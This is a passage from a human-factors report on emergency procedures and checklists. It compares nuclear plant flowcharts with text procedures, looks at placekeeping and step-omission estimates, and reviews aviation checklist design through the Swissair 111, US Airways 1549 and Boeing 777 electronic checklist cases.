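Crews with paper flowcharts made about twice as many errors as the computer group and failed to correct 65 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for the computer group. Their most common source of error was misinterpreting a statement in the procedure, so the flowchart format had evidently not made the instructions easy to understand. If the charts grouped several conditions in one box, as those at boiling-water plants often do, the study provides little evidence about charts that present one decision at a time.

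The error counts are also hard to interpret. The researchers counted any departure from the computer's path as an error, but they told only the computer group to follow the procedure word for word. The crews had little experience with either format, and those using flowcharts improved considerably between the two phases. One crew that studied the flowcharts beforehand responded about as quickly as the crews with the computer. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain much of the difference.

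The nuclear industry adopted flowcharts without waiting for a direct comparison with text. Brookhaven National Laboratory reports that the Electric Power Research Institute required on-screen procedures for new reactors to use logic diagrams or flowcharts. The institute drew on French experience and asked designers to validate each procedure on a simulator. Validation can show that a crew is able to use a flowchart, but not that the crew would have made more errors with a two-column procedure.

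None of these studies compares two-column text with algorithmic flowcharts when used by licensed crews. Such a trial would have to be large. If crews made the wrong decision 2 per cent of the time with text and 1 per cent with flowcharts, researchers would need about 2,300 decisions in each format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 20 decisions per simulator run, they would need about 115 runs per format, and probably more because decisions by the same crew are not independent. The scenarios would also need to include conditions that change after the crew has passed the steps that check them, because otherwise the trial would not test the main weakness of flowcharts.

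Until someone runs such a trial, Barnes and colleagues' advice to match the format to the task is reasonable. A flowchart suits diagnosis, where the crew answers a series of questions to find the right procedure. The recovery that follows involves many actions and requires more detail, so text suits it better. An instruction such as restarting the coolant pumps belongs in the text as a continuing step, because its conditions may be met long after the crew first reads it.

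## Keeping one's place and running procedures in parallel

The crew has to remember a continuing step while reading the steps that follow. Placekeeping means tracking which steps are done, which is current and which remain. With paper procedures the crew does this by hand, which becomes much harder when several procedures are open together. Boiling-water plants regularly need several at once, so their designers began to place procedures side by side on one large sheet.

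### How crews lose their place

Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, lists distraction, fatigue, task overload and complacency as reasons a flight crew may neglect a step. After an interruption, the reader remembers the last step he read out, which may not be the last step a colleague finished. Suppose a supervisor reads "Open valve 7" and takes a telephone call before the operator reports back. If he resumes at the next step, the valve may stay closed. If he repeats the step, opening the valve twice does no harm, but adding a fixed amount of water twice could matter. Circling the step number when the work starts and drawing a line through it when the work is finished helps the reader keep track.

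Cross-references cause trouble because some require the reader to come back and others do not. Boring's *Human Reliability Considerations for the Transition from Analog to Digital Control Technology* gives an example in which the crew starts in a procedure for abnormal operation, moves to the entry procedure E-0 and then to E-3, the tube-rupture procedure, and does not return to the first two. In Ginna's E-3, however, a crew that has worked ahead later has to go back for seven earlier steps, and the current page has no mark to remind them.

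Crews sometimes loop through a paper procedure several times before they find the readings they need for a diagnosis, according to *Human Reliability Analysis for Computerized Procedures* (Boring, Gertman and Le Blanc, 2011). On the second pass the boxes are already ticked, so a tick no longer shows whether the crew has done the step this time.

A crew running several procedures at once has to keep its place in each. Barnes and colleagues reproduce a text procedure that begins by telling the crew to carry out a second one, for verifying plant safety, at the same time. Boring and colleagues consider keeping place in parallel procedures especially hard for the shift supervisor, and say that crews are most likely to skip steps when they face several actions and procedures at once. The walk-throughs at Crystal River showed the same difficulty.

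Continuing steps are out of sight once the reader turns the page. A reader who resumes at the right line can still have lost track of several earlier instructions that remain in effect.

Boring and colleagues expect a skipped step usually to cause only a delay, because crew members check each other and the procedures often return to the same points. A delay becomes serious when there is little time to act. Deliberate skipping carries a different risk, since an operator who thinks he knows the fault may jump past preparatory steps that later ones depend on. These are the judgements of experienced analysts and are not based on a count of errors in emergencies.

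### Estimates of how often people skip steps

The best-known figures come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented it in draft form, and the final tables followed in 1983. THERP gives separate estimates for lists of up to ten items and longer lists, and for lists with and without check-off marks. The table below applies these estimates to 20 steps.

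| Type of list | Chance of omitting each step | Expected omissions in 20 steps | Chance of at least one omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with check-off | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Short, without check-off | 0.003 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Long, with check-off | 0.003 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Long, without check-off | 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |

A single 20-step procedure counts as a long list. Without check-off marks, the expected number of omissions is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, or one for every five uses. With marks, it falls to 0.06, or about one for every 17 uses. The short-list rows apply if the writer divides the procedure into two lists of ten. The benefit of check-off depends on people using the marks properly, and THERP gives no credit for ticking a whole column at the end.

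The last column assumes that omissions are independent. Interruptions break this assumption, because a reader who resumes three lines too far down after one misses three steps together. The expected number of omissions could still be 0.2, but they would be concentrated in fewer runs, with more in each.

The sharp division at ten items is also artificial. Without check-off marks, the expected number of omissions is 0.03 for ten steps and 0.11 for eleven, but one extra step would not more than triple a real crew's omissions. The figures are best read as a rough ranking, with fewer omissions when crews use check-off marks and more when lists are long.

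Swain and Guttmann had few records of errors in nuclear plants to calculate these probabilities from, so they relied largely on expert judgement, informed by data from other kinds of work. They allowed for an error of about a factor of three in either direction, which puts the estimate for a long list without marks between about 0.003 and 0.03. That range overlaps with the range for a long list with marks, so the table cannot be used to measure how much check-off marks help.

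For a quick first calculation, THERP uses much more pessimistic failure probabilities. *Considerations for the Treatment of Computerized Procedures in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Gertman, 2012) gives them as 0.05 for each critical step, or 0.025 if operators can recover from the error. Over 20 critical steps, the expected number of failures is one without recovery and 0.5 with it. These values cover any failure to perform the step correctly, so they do not contradict the lower omission estimates. Analysts use them to find the tasks that deserve closer study.

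Boring and Gertman also point out that THERP treats errors in using written procedures as omissions. The table above does not cover steps done in the wrong order or too early, although both are likely when a crew runs procedures in parallel. They add that nobody has validated the 1983 values against modern control-room equipment. In *Validating THERP*, Shirley, Smidts and colleagues (2015) were still assessing what a full-scale validation would involve. The method remained in use, and an NRC course by Boring and Gertman (2016), *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, still taught it.

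### Four ways to show a continuing step

Check-off marks suit steps that have an end. The reader can never tick off and forget a continuing step such as "From now on, if the tank level falls below 10 per cent, stop pump A". Procedure writers have four main ways to keep such a step in force.

Procedure writers can repeat a monitoring instruction at intervals. This needs no new symbols and puts the reminder where the reader will see it, but it leaves gaps. If the instruction appears every ten steps and each step takes 30 seconds, the reminders are five minutes apart. A tank losing 3 per cent of its capacity a minute would drop by 15 percentage points between reminders and could fall below its limit without the operator noticing. Repeating the instruction more often shortens the gaps but makes the procedure longer.

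A bracket avoids the gaps by running alongside every step that the instruction governs. In an example chart that Barnes and colleagues reproduce, one instruction's bracket covers steps 3 to 13 and another's covers steps 6 to 13, so a reader at step 8 can see that both instructions apply. They recommend brackets for override steps, which take precedence over the steps around them when a stated condition arises. But a bracket has to stay in one piece, and a page break anywhere between steps 2 and 13 of the same chart would destroy the graphic. Brackets therefore work well on a large sheet but badly in a notebook, and many overlapping brackets would be hard to tell apart.

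Bound procedures can instead use a fold-out page, an extra sheet that opens beyond the edge of the notebook and stays visible while the reader turns the other pages. It can list all of a procedure's continuing steps in one place. Boring says that paper fold-outs are difficult to use, but doesn't say how often they fail. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the list stays the same throughout, so the reader has to work out which items apply at each step. The reader also has to remember to look at the sheet.

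The fourth method assigns the monitoring to another person, as Westinghouse plants do for the critical safety functions. The monitoring then doesn't depend on the procedure reader glancing at the right part of a page. However, the plant needs a spare person, who has to interrupt a busy supervisor and be heard. In one of the American simulator runs, a colleague saw the relief tank burst but never told the supervisor.

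These methods suit different durations. A bracket is enough for an instruction that covers a dozen steps on one sheet. A condition that matters for the whole accident, such as adequate cooling of the core, justifies assigning a person to monitor it. Repetition and fold-outs are weaker, because a reader focused on the current step can easily miss them. Any of the four is better than a single IF that the crew reads once. Boring notes that a crew working down a fixed sequence in a paper procedure generally has no way to pause and wait for the plant to change, and that continuing steps partly make up for this.

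### Why boiling-water plants put procedures side by side

The owners of General Electric boiling-water reactors built their guidelines around the quantities a crew has to control, and one accident can disturb several of these quantities. If a pipe breaks inside the containment, for example, the water level in the reactor falls while the containment heats up. The crew cannot wait until it has restored the level to start controlling the temperature, so the guidelines require it to carry out several procedures at once.

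The first versions of the emergency procedures were text in bound notebooks. According to flowchart designers interviewed by Barnes and colleagues, operators found these hard to use because they had to follow steps on several pages at once. Since a notebook opens at only one place, the supervisor could turn back and forth and remember a line number for each procedure, or lay out several notebooks and look from one to another. Either way, most of the remaining steps were out of sight.

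Human factors staff at the manufacturer and the utilities thought a graphic layout would help. The result was the big-picture flowchart, a large sheet with each procedure printed as a column. The owners' group wrote Revision 4 of its guidelines so that plants could easily convert them to flowcharts, but each plant could still choose its own format.

A well-drawn sheet helps readers keep their place without the page-turning a notebook would require. They can look ahead to see what remains and look back for override steps that still apply. They can leave one column for another and find their way back by remembering its position on the sheet. Lines between columns show where one procedure leads into another.

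### What the simple layout costs

Side-by-side columns work only if each one stays short and straight. An algorithmic flowchart tends to spread across the page as its paths divide. Several such charts side by side would be too large for one sheet and too tangled for a reader who keeps moving between them. Designers therefore simplify the columns by combining several conditions in one box, leaving out many of the exits and reducing the technical detail.

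Combining conditions brings back the compound decisions that algorithmic flowcharts remove. Barnes and colleagues show both versions of a procedure in which the crew deliberately lowers the reactor's water level, a way of reducing its power. The algorithmic chart has a separate decision for each reading. The big-picture chart has a single box, which tells the crew to restore the water supply when any of the following is true:

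- Reactor power is below 6 per cent.
- The water level is below −86 inches on the level scale.
- All the relief valves remain closed and the pressure in the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor, is below 3.5 pounds per square inch.

The box is much smaller than the chain of diamonds, but the reader has to notice that the last condition has two parts. If he treats low drywell pressure as enough, he may restore the water too early and let the power rise again.

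Some boxes are far worse. One from a working chart begins with a WHEN condition about reactor pressure. It then gives an instruction to start injecting water slowly, lists five systems for doing so, and ends with an UNTIL clause containing three sets of circumstances, two of which have two parts each. Barnes and colleagues found this box very confusing and thought a series of simple decisions would be much easier to follow.

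The big-picture chart also saves space by leaving out the exits. In many columns, the crew takes the first action and goes on to the next only if the reading has not returned to a safe, stable value. An algorithmic chart would print a question after each action, with one line leading to the next action and another leading out. The big-picture chart omits these questions, so the reader has to know what counts as recovered and keep checking for it. This may be obvious to an experienced operator, but a new one may stop too soon, when the level has risen and is about to fall again. The reduced detail is also hardest on new operators, as it is in any flowchart.

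Grouping avoids the rigid order and hidden reasons of the algorithmic format, and a plain list of actions fits easily into a column. Barnes and colleagues conclude that big-picture charts support decisions no better than text procedures do. The case for the charts therefore depends on whether they help a crew do several things at once.

### Watching up to eight paths

A crew may have to follow as many as eight paths at once, some of them on different sheets. A supervisor who spent 15 seconds on each path would need two minutes to look at all eight, not counting the time to order an action or hear the reply. When the paths are on separate sheets, he also loses the single view that was the reason for the format.

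A licensing examiner told Barnes and colleagues about a related danger, "tunnel vision". A supervisor absorbed in restoring the water level may stop looking at the containment column, even though it is still printed on the sheet. None of the big-picture charts the researchers examined had anything to alert the supervisor that another path needed attention.

The format also relies heavily on training, because the crew has to decide which path to follow first. Barnes and colleagues accept that no procedure can replace training. But they worry that people think less clearly under stress, so a procedure meant to reduce mistakes in an emergency should not need its readers to be at their best.

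They nevertheless report that the charts appear to work because crews watch the critical readings and concentrate on the path for the one furthest from normal. The readings also help operators keep their place. Since the crew usually takes the next step in a column only when conditions get worse, an experienced operator can tell from the water level roughly how far down the water-level column he should be. If he is interrupted, he can find his place again from the instruments without relying on memory.

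This solves part of the problem well, and works best in columns where each step responds to a further decline in one reading. It works less well for actions that don't change that reading, such as bypassing a safety interlock that the crew must later restore. It also assumes that the crew is still looking at all the readings, which crews with tunnel vision stop doing.

"Furthest from normal" needs interpretation too, since water level and temperature have no common scale. The crew also needs to see how fast each is changing. In a hypothetical case, the water level has fallen 30 inches and becomes dangerous at 100, while the containment is 20 degrees too hot and becomes dangerous at 25. The temperature has used up four-fifths of its margin and the level less than a third. But if the level is falling by 10 inches a minute and the temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, the level will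 reach its limit in seven minutes and the temperature in ten, so the crew should deal with the level first. If they went only by distance from normal, they would start in the wrong column.

The evidence that the charts work is mostly testimony. Barnes and colleagues relied on the flowcharts themselves and on interviews with licensing examiners and three firms that produced such charts. One of the firms, General Electric, had helped develop the guidelines and sold charts based on them. The interviewees knew the problems of the earlier notebooks well, and their account of why text failed is convincing, but they were less well placed to judge how many errors remained.

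Some later studies of crews provide indirect evidence on this question. Placekeeping may explain part of the difference between the paper and computer groups in the trial at Kuosheng, a boiling-water plant. However, the paper group's main difficulty was misinterpreting statements, which is consistent with the problems caused by putting several conditions in one box. In the American simulator study, crews that split up to look for a leak reached the cool-down stage sooner than crews that alternated between tasks, but this may be because they were more capable.

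That result still suggests a sensible way to use a big-picture chart. The supervisor can follow the path that matters most while a second person watches the remaining readings and calls out any that approach a limit. The sheet makes this easier than a notebook because both people can see every column and point to the same step.

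## Paper checklists for aircraft emergencies

Boiling-water plants can spread several procedures across one large sheet, but a flight deck has no room for that. Airline pilots usually keep their paper non-normal checklists in a quick reference handbook, which one pilot reads while the other flies. Pilots may also have very little time to read it. In April 1988, an 18-foot (5.5-metre) section of fuselage broke away from a Boeing 737 that was levelling off at 24,000 feet. According to *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), the crew took 13 minutes to descend and land, and estimated that they completed all or large parts of 17 checklists in that time, mostly from memory. One of them consulted the emergency checklists only twice, once to find a landing speed and once for the evacuation.

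Burian directed a NASA study of aircraft emergencies. Her team analysed airlines' checklists, interviewed pilots and checklist writers, and watched crews in simulators and on ordinary flights. In *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*, Burian (2006) reports that the checklist writers were generally engineers or pilots. Human factors researchers had given them little guidance, so they relied on the aircraft's technical requirements, past practice and their own judgement.

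### Finding the right checklist

When a warning message appears on the flight deck, the pilot looks for a checklist with the same name. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) describes this exact match between message and title as the main industry standard. Below the title, a checklist may have a condition statement, which briefly describes when the checklist applies. Some handbooks also include a picture of the lit warning light. All three help the pilot confirm that he has opened the right page.

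Matching checklists to warning messages is little help when the aircraft's sensors have not detected the problem. If a pilot smells smoke without a warning message, and the handbook has separate checklists for air-conditioning smoke and electrical smoke, the pilot has to decide which kind it is before choosing a checklist. Nuclear crews with event-based procedures face the same difficulty.

A checklist can also have the right title but the wrong instructions. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reviewed incident reports that pilots had filed voluntarily. In one report, a crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and turned to the hydraulic-failure checklist, whose writers had considered only failures in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. A condition statement limiting the checklist to flight would have shown the crew that it didn't apply, but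 they would still have needed instructions for a failure on the ground.

### Memory items

Memory items save the time it takes to find a page. They make sense when a delay of perhaps half a minute would do more harm than a mistake, for example when the pilots need oxygen. However, Burian and colleagues cite laboratory research showing that people under stress attend to fewer things and can hold less information in mind. Stress affects well-practised movements, such as handling the flight controls, much less. A short action that pilots have rehearsed many times is therefore a better memory item than a calculation or a series of conditions.

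Some pilots in the incident reports wanted fewer memory items. One argued that reading the steps was worth the extra time because the crew was more likely to do them correctly. Another described a memory item for cabin smoke on the Boeing 757 that switched off two fans. On the ground, one of those fans was the main source of cooling for the electronic equipment, so switching it off could cause a second problem. Several reports did not mention anyone opening the handbook after the memory items, although the crews may have done so. Any crew that did not open it would have missed the remaining steps and the chance to check what they had done from memory.

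When Burian and colleagues wrote in 2005, researchers had not settled which items pilots should memorise. Several airlines and some manufacturers were already reducing the number of memorised items.

### Order and branches

The order of a checklist has to suit both the aircraft and the pilot. If a system needs ten seconds to respond to one step, the writer has to include that wait before the next. Burian distinguishes this engineering requirement from whether the order makes sense to the reader. In one of the incident reports, a pilot complained that his training and procedures led crews to put on oxygen masks before smoke goggles. On his aircraft the goggles had to go on first, so a pilot who needed them after putting on his mask had to take it off again.

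Many steps begin with "if", so the reader has to skip those that do not apply. Some checklists for the failure of both engines have lines in the margin to show where each answer leads, like a small flowchart.

Other branches send the pilot to a different checklist or a table of landing speeds. The pilot also has to return to the normal checklists before landing. One American airline tried to avoid these jumps with an approach it called "get in-stay in". Each emergency checklist contained everything the crew needed until the end of the flight, including the normal checks for descent and landing and the relevant steps from other emergency checklists. This gave the crew fewer chances to lose their place but made each checklist longer.

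A checklist that sends pilots back to an earlier step should also state when to stop repeating the steps. One pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the procedure six times in a row. Many pilots seemed to have no guidance on how many times to repeat a procedure that was not working.

### Length, layout and the decision to land

A short checklist leaves more time for flying, but it may omit something the pilot will need later. Burian and colleagues give the example of a hydraulic failure at cruising altitude, which may affect the flaps during the approach and then the brakes and steering on the runway. A busy crew may have forgotten these effects by then. The researchers found no standard for balancing brevity against reminders of such effects. Checklist writers also add steps to guard against very unlikely errors or to protect the airline from legal claims.

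The number of lines in a checklist is a poor measure of how long it takes to complete, because one step may take a second and another several minutes. A writer can get a better estimate by having a crew run the checklist in a simulator while they also fly, talk to air traffic control and prepare to land.

Layout affects whether pilots notice the most important steps. In one incident, a crew with a flap problem should have landed with the flaps at 20 degrees, but they landed with them at 30 because both pilots missed the instruction, which was buried in the text. The reporting pilot suggested bolder type. Putting the setting on its own line, with white space around it, would also make it easier to find.

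Type size matters most when smoke reduces visibility. In her case study of an accident, Burian (2004) noted that larger type was desirable for smoke and fire checklists but that the type in the accident aircraft's checklists appeared rather small. The industry had only recently begun to use larger type. Larger type takes up more space, so writers have to add pages or remove words.

The instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport can appear at the beginning, middle or end of a checklist. A crew can usually deal with overheated air from an engine and continue the flight, but with a fire they may need to descend before they know whether their actions have worked. Landing early also carries risks, including a hurried approach to an unfamiliar airport and possible injuries if the passengers evacuate. Burian and colleagues cite a count of cargo smoke alarms between 1994 and 1999 in which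 false alarms outnumbered real ones by 200 to 1, so diverting for every alarm would have been unnecessary in nearly all cases. But ignoring the one real fire could lead to the loss of the aircraft, so the ratio alone is not enough to decide whether crews should divert.

### Degani and Wiener's study of normal checklists

Human factors researchers paid little attention to aircraft checklists until the late 1980s. After the 1987 Detroit accident, in which the crew missed the checklist containing the flap setting, the National Transportation Safety Board asked for research into better ways to present checklists. It also wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, to set criteria for checklist typography. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) traces NASA's work on checklists to the board's request for research.

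In *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) studied the normal checklist by riding in airliner cockpits to watch crews at work, interviewing pilots and examining accident and incident reports. They found that some pilots read out several items together instead of waiting for an answer to each, and some answered from memory without looking at the control. A crew might also resume at the wrong place after an interruption, or leave a checklist unfinished without noticing.

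AIN notes that the researchers also found social reasons for misusing or skipping a checklist. For example, a first officer may hesitate to insist on a checklist that the captain has forgotten to call for, and a crew running late may hurry through one.

Based on these observations, Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots reply with the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", because a pilot can say "set" without looking. They also recommended splitting long checklists into shorter ones for particular stages of the flight, with the most important items near the beginning in case someone interrupts. They advised pilots to finish by saying "checklist complete" aloud so that both know no items remain.

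Some of this advice also applies to emergency checklists. Stating the actual setting guards against false confirmation in any checklist, and a completion call marks the end of any sequence. The advice on order is harder to apply, because the aircraft may require emergency actions in a fixed order, whereas pilots using a normal checklist are only confirming settings, so its writer can often move an important item to the top. In guidance that Burian quotes, the FAA similarly describes emergency and abnormal checklists as procedures, while the items on a normal checklist may be unrelated.

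### How crews handled reported emergencies

Burian and Barshi found 107 incident reports filed between January 1999 and July 2000 that described relevant emergencies or abnormal situations. They called an event "textbook" if it generally involved a single failure that crews practised in the simulator and that had a good checklist.

| Type of event | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
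| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Non-textbook | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| All | 25 | 82 | 107 |

Crews handled 86 per cent of the textbook events well but only 7 per cent of the others. These figures do not measure how often crews fail in airline emergencies, because pilots tend to file reports when something has gone wrong, and nobody checked their accounts.

The definitions also partly explain the gap. An event without a good checklist was unlikely to count as "textbook", and the researchers could classify an event as "not handled well" because of a problem with the checklist, even if the pilots responded sensibly. Multiple failures are also harder to manage whatever the checklist's format. The table is better evidence of where problems arise than of how many a better checklist would prevent.

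Training may widen the gap further. Burian and colleagues report that simulator instructors typically gave crews one failure after another and often reset the simulator before the crew had finished. The checklist also usually worked in the simulator. A crew trained this way gets little practice deciding what to do when the last step has not solved the problem.

### Swissair 111 and the combined smoke checklist

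On 2 September 1998, less than an hour after Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva, the pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. At first they could not tell whether it came from a fire or the air conditioning, and they judged the air conditioning more likely. A hidden fire was spreading above the ceiling. About 21 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

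Many handbooks at that time had separate checklists for different kinds of smoke. Burian (2016), in *Integrated Checklists for Un-alerted Smoke, Fire, and Fumes*, adds that older versions put the instruction to land at the end or left it out. A crew could therefore spend a long time switching systems off and on while the fire grew.

The accident did more than almost any other to make the industry reconsider this approach. In 2004, Flight Safety Foundation brought together manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations, and the following year the group produced a template for a single checklist covering all smoke, fire and fumes that the aircraft has not detected. The checklist begins with the reminder "Diversion may be required". The crew then puts on masks and goggles if necessary, establishes communication with the cabin crew, and cuts power to the equipment that has most often caused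 smoke on that type of aircraft, all of which they can do without knowing the source.

The next steps depend on what the crew can see. If food is burning in a galley oven, they extinguish the fire and visually confirm that it is out. They can then consider restoring the equipment they switched off. If they cannot find the source, they isolate other likely causes and start diverting to the nearest suitable airport. They work through the air conditioning, electrical and other systems one at a time only after starting the diversion, and only if they are not about to land. If the smoke continues after all these steps, they consider landing immediately.

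This template is a symptom-based procedure with event-based parts, much like the Westinghouse design. The early steps are useful whatever is burning, and the crew looks for the cause after turning towards an airport. The template also has a continuing step, printed only once, in which the crew switches to the smoke-removal checklist if smoke or fumes become the greatest threat at any time.

The design works less well when a fire starts somewhere unusual, because the first power cuts are based on past experience with the aircraft type, which may not include newly installed equipment. Investigators linked the probable start of the Swissair fire to wiring for a recently added entertainment system, and the switch crews used to cut cabin power did not disconnect that system.

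A combined checklist could have prompted the Swissair crew to prepare for an emergency landing sooner, but it probably could not have saved the aircraft. Canadian investigators calculated that even if the pilots had begun the fastest possible descent when they first radioed for help, they would have lost control before landing at Halifax. Less flammable insulation or earlier detection of the fire would have offered a better chance of preventing the crash.

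Burian later examined 11 handbooks from seven North American airlines, covering five types of aircraft. Ten had a combined checklist for most kinds of undetected smoke. All ten checklists included an instruction to divert, three at or near the beginning and seven in the middle. Five also included an instruction not to delay landing to finish the remaining steps. The airlines had clearly changed their checklists, but Burian examined only the documents, so her review does not show how much faster crews diverted.

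### US Airways 1549 and the missing minutes

The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 easily recognised what had failed. On 15 January 2009, soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, their Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The first officer turned to the checklist for a dual engine failure. Its writers had assumed that the engines would fail at high altitude, where a crew would have time to try restarting them, and had put the steps for landing on water near the end. The aircraft came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, with most of the checklist unread. All 155 people on board survived.

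The checklist was written for the right event but the wrong amount of time. In a simplified example, an aircraft gliding at a steady descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute has 20 minutes from 30,000 feet but only two from 3,000. A checklist that suits the first case can be useless in the second. Burian's 2014 study describes assumptions about the time available, and about whether the crew's actions will work, as an issue in many emergency checklists.

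Writers could address this by starting the checklist with a question about altitude. Below a set altitude, the crew would go straight to a few steps that prepare the aircraft for landing. Separate checklists for high and low altitude would also work, but the pilot would have to choose between them. In both designs, a procedure for a known event also uses a reading that the pilot can check immediately.

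A low-altitude version of the checklist would have given the crew a better chance of reaching the water-landing steps, but it could not have repaired the engines. One step they missed was pressing a switch that closes openings in the lower fuselage to keep water out. The impact tore a much larger opening, so the switch would have made little difference. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, before the crew reached that step. His knowledge and flying skill contributed a good deal to the successful landing.

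### Guidance from regulators

The UK Civil Aviation Authority publishes guidance on paper emergency checklists as CAP 676. Burian considered the 2006 edition and its companion on electronic checklists among the most complete guidance then available, but found that neither fully covered everything a writer had to consider. Her own list includes factors outside the checklist itself, such as the crew's workload, the stage of the flight, the weather and the terrain below.

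In May 2008, the US FAA issued a one-page notice drawing airlines' attention to the combined smoke template. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus and Boeing had agreed on a common approach to merging these checklists, but that experts were disappointed that regulators had not made the changes compulsory. Many of the checklists now in use are nonetheless based on the template and the group's related work, according to SKYbrary's *Checklists and Procedures for Non-Alerted Fire/Smoke/Fume Events* (2026).

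Voluntary adoption depends on writers knowing that the guidance exists. When the FAA revised its advice on in-flight fires in 2014, it mentioned neither the template nor its own notice. Burian suggests that some checklist writers may never have heard of either. Some of the handbooks she examined had separate checklists for newer hazards, such as an overheating tablet computer used for flight documents. An airline may have good reason to keep such a checklist separate when the source of the smoke is obvious, but if it adds too many, pilots dealing with smoke will again have to search through a long list.

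## Electronic checklists on the flight deck

An electronic checklist is a flight-deck display that presents checklists and tracks their completion. It can bring up the page that matches a fault, keep the pilot's place and detect whether the pilot has moved the right switch. Boeing designed the 777's version in the 1990s to prevent the errors that pilots make with paper checklists, and it addresses nearly all of them to some extent. But NASA simulator experiments from the same period suggest that pilots pay less attention to the equipment itself when they can see an item marked as complete.

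### Four grades of electronic checklist

Electronic checklists differ mainly in how much information they receive from the aircraft.

| Grade | What the display adds | What the pilot still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display | The text, on a screen | Choose the checklist, keep his place and check every item |
| Pilot-ticked | A marker that moves down the list as the pilot ticks items | Choose the checklist and check every item |
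| Sensed | Automatic marking of items whose completion the aircraft detects | Choose the checklist and check the items that have no sensor |
| Linked to fault messages | The checklist that matches a fault the aircraft has detected | Judge whether the message is right, act, and check the items that have no sensor |

A tablet with checklists is usually at the lower end of this range. In the literature review *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, Myers (2016) points out that such a device cannot detect whether the pilot has completed an item, so it does not warn of mistakes.

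On the 777, a sensed item turns green when the aircraft detects the required setting. The pilot has to mark other items manually, such as briefing the cabin crew, because no sensor can detect them. A sensor on a switch shows only the switch's position. The valve it controls may not have moved, as happened with the relief valve at Three Mile Island.

### How the Boeing 777 checklist works

In the 1980s, accident research by Boeing and others showed that crews' checklist errors had contributed to a substantial number of accidents and incidents. According to Boorman, the main goals of Boeing's designers were to prevent these errors and to avoid introducing new ones. The 777's electronic checklist was certified in 1996.

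Suppose a hydraulic pump fails at cruising altitude. The aircraft displays a fault message and places the matching non-normal checklist in a queue. The pilot opens it with a cursor control, and a box marks the current line. When he switches off the pump, the line turns green and the box moves to the next line. If the next steps depend on whether the pressure has recovered, the box moves to the correct branch and the steps on the other branch turn cyan. A step that must be done during landing moves to the Landing checklist, where he will see it when he needs it.

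Boorman's fifteen paper errors show which problem each feature addresses.

| Error with a paper checklist | What the 777 display does |
|---|---|
| 1. Skipping an item | Moves the box to the unfinished item and withholds the "checklist complete" message |
| 2. Losing one's place after a distraction | Returns to the same place |
| 3. Selecting the wrong switch | Leaves the sensed item unmarked |
| 4. Confirming an item that is not complete | Leaves the sensed item unmarked and withholds the "checklist complete" message |
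| 5. Struggling with pages or a dropped checklist | Stays fixed to the panel and needs only one hand |
| 6. Being unable to read in poor light | Is readable in any light |
| 7. Skipping one normal checklist and doing the next | Always shows the next unfinished checklist in the sequence |
| 8. Omitting all the normal checklists for a critical stage of flight | Gives no warning, but shows the missed checklist when a pilot next opens the display |
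| 9. Doing the wrong non-normal checklist for a fault message | Places the correct one in the queue |
| 10. Skipping a non-normal checklist or leaving it unfinished | Keeps it in the queue and shows an amber "non-normal" sign |
| 11. Doing the steps on the wrong branch | Moves the box to the correct branch |
| 12. Forgetting steps put off until later in the flight | Adds them to the Approach or Landing checklist |
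| 13. Forgetting notes and new operating limits | Collects them for review before the Approach checklist can be complete |
| 14. Doing conflicting steps after several related failures | Combines the correct steps in one checklist and suppresses the others |
| 15. Making errors because of overload in a multiple failure | Takes less time and mental effort than paper |

The last entry is a hoped-for result of the whole design, not a separate feature. The display can catch a switch error only if the item has a sensor, and it can select a checklist only if the aircraft has detected the fault. A pilot who smells smoke before any warning appears still has to choose a checklist from a menu. Pilots can also override steps, which is necessary when a step does not suit the situation, but they may skip a needed step by mistake.

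The 777 design did not prevent error 8. The display shows the next checklist only when a pilot opens it, so a crew that forgets checklists altogether gets no reminder. Boorman proposed an automatic alert for when a crew is about to take off or land with the relevant checklist unfinished. No aircraft had such an alert in 2001, but Myers reports that the 787 and later versions of the 777 have one.

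### Detroit and Houston with an electronic checklist

Boorman considers how the two accidents described at the start of the report might have gone if only the checklist had been different. At Detroit in 1987, a 777 display would have shown the first officer the skipped Taxi checklist when he tried to open the next one. The flaps line would have remained incomplete until the flaps and slats reached their planned take-off position. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash.

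This is a convincing case because the first officer did turn to a checklist before take-off. If both pilots had been too distracted to read any checklist, they would have made error 8, and the display would not have warned them.

At Houston in 1996, the captain missed the checklist line for the hydraulic pumps. The box on an electronic checklist would have stopped at that line, and Boorman argues that the accident would then never have begun. This seems likely, though less certain than he suggests. With a pilot-ticked display, the captain could have ticked the line from habit without touching the switch. With a sensed item, the line would have turned green only when the pumps were on high flow, but he could still have overridden it. The display would also have done little to help once the aircraft was approaching too fast, because the crew never called for the Landing checklist and the original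 777 design had no alert for a missed checklist.

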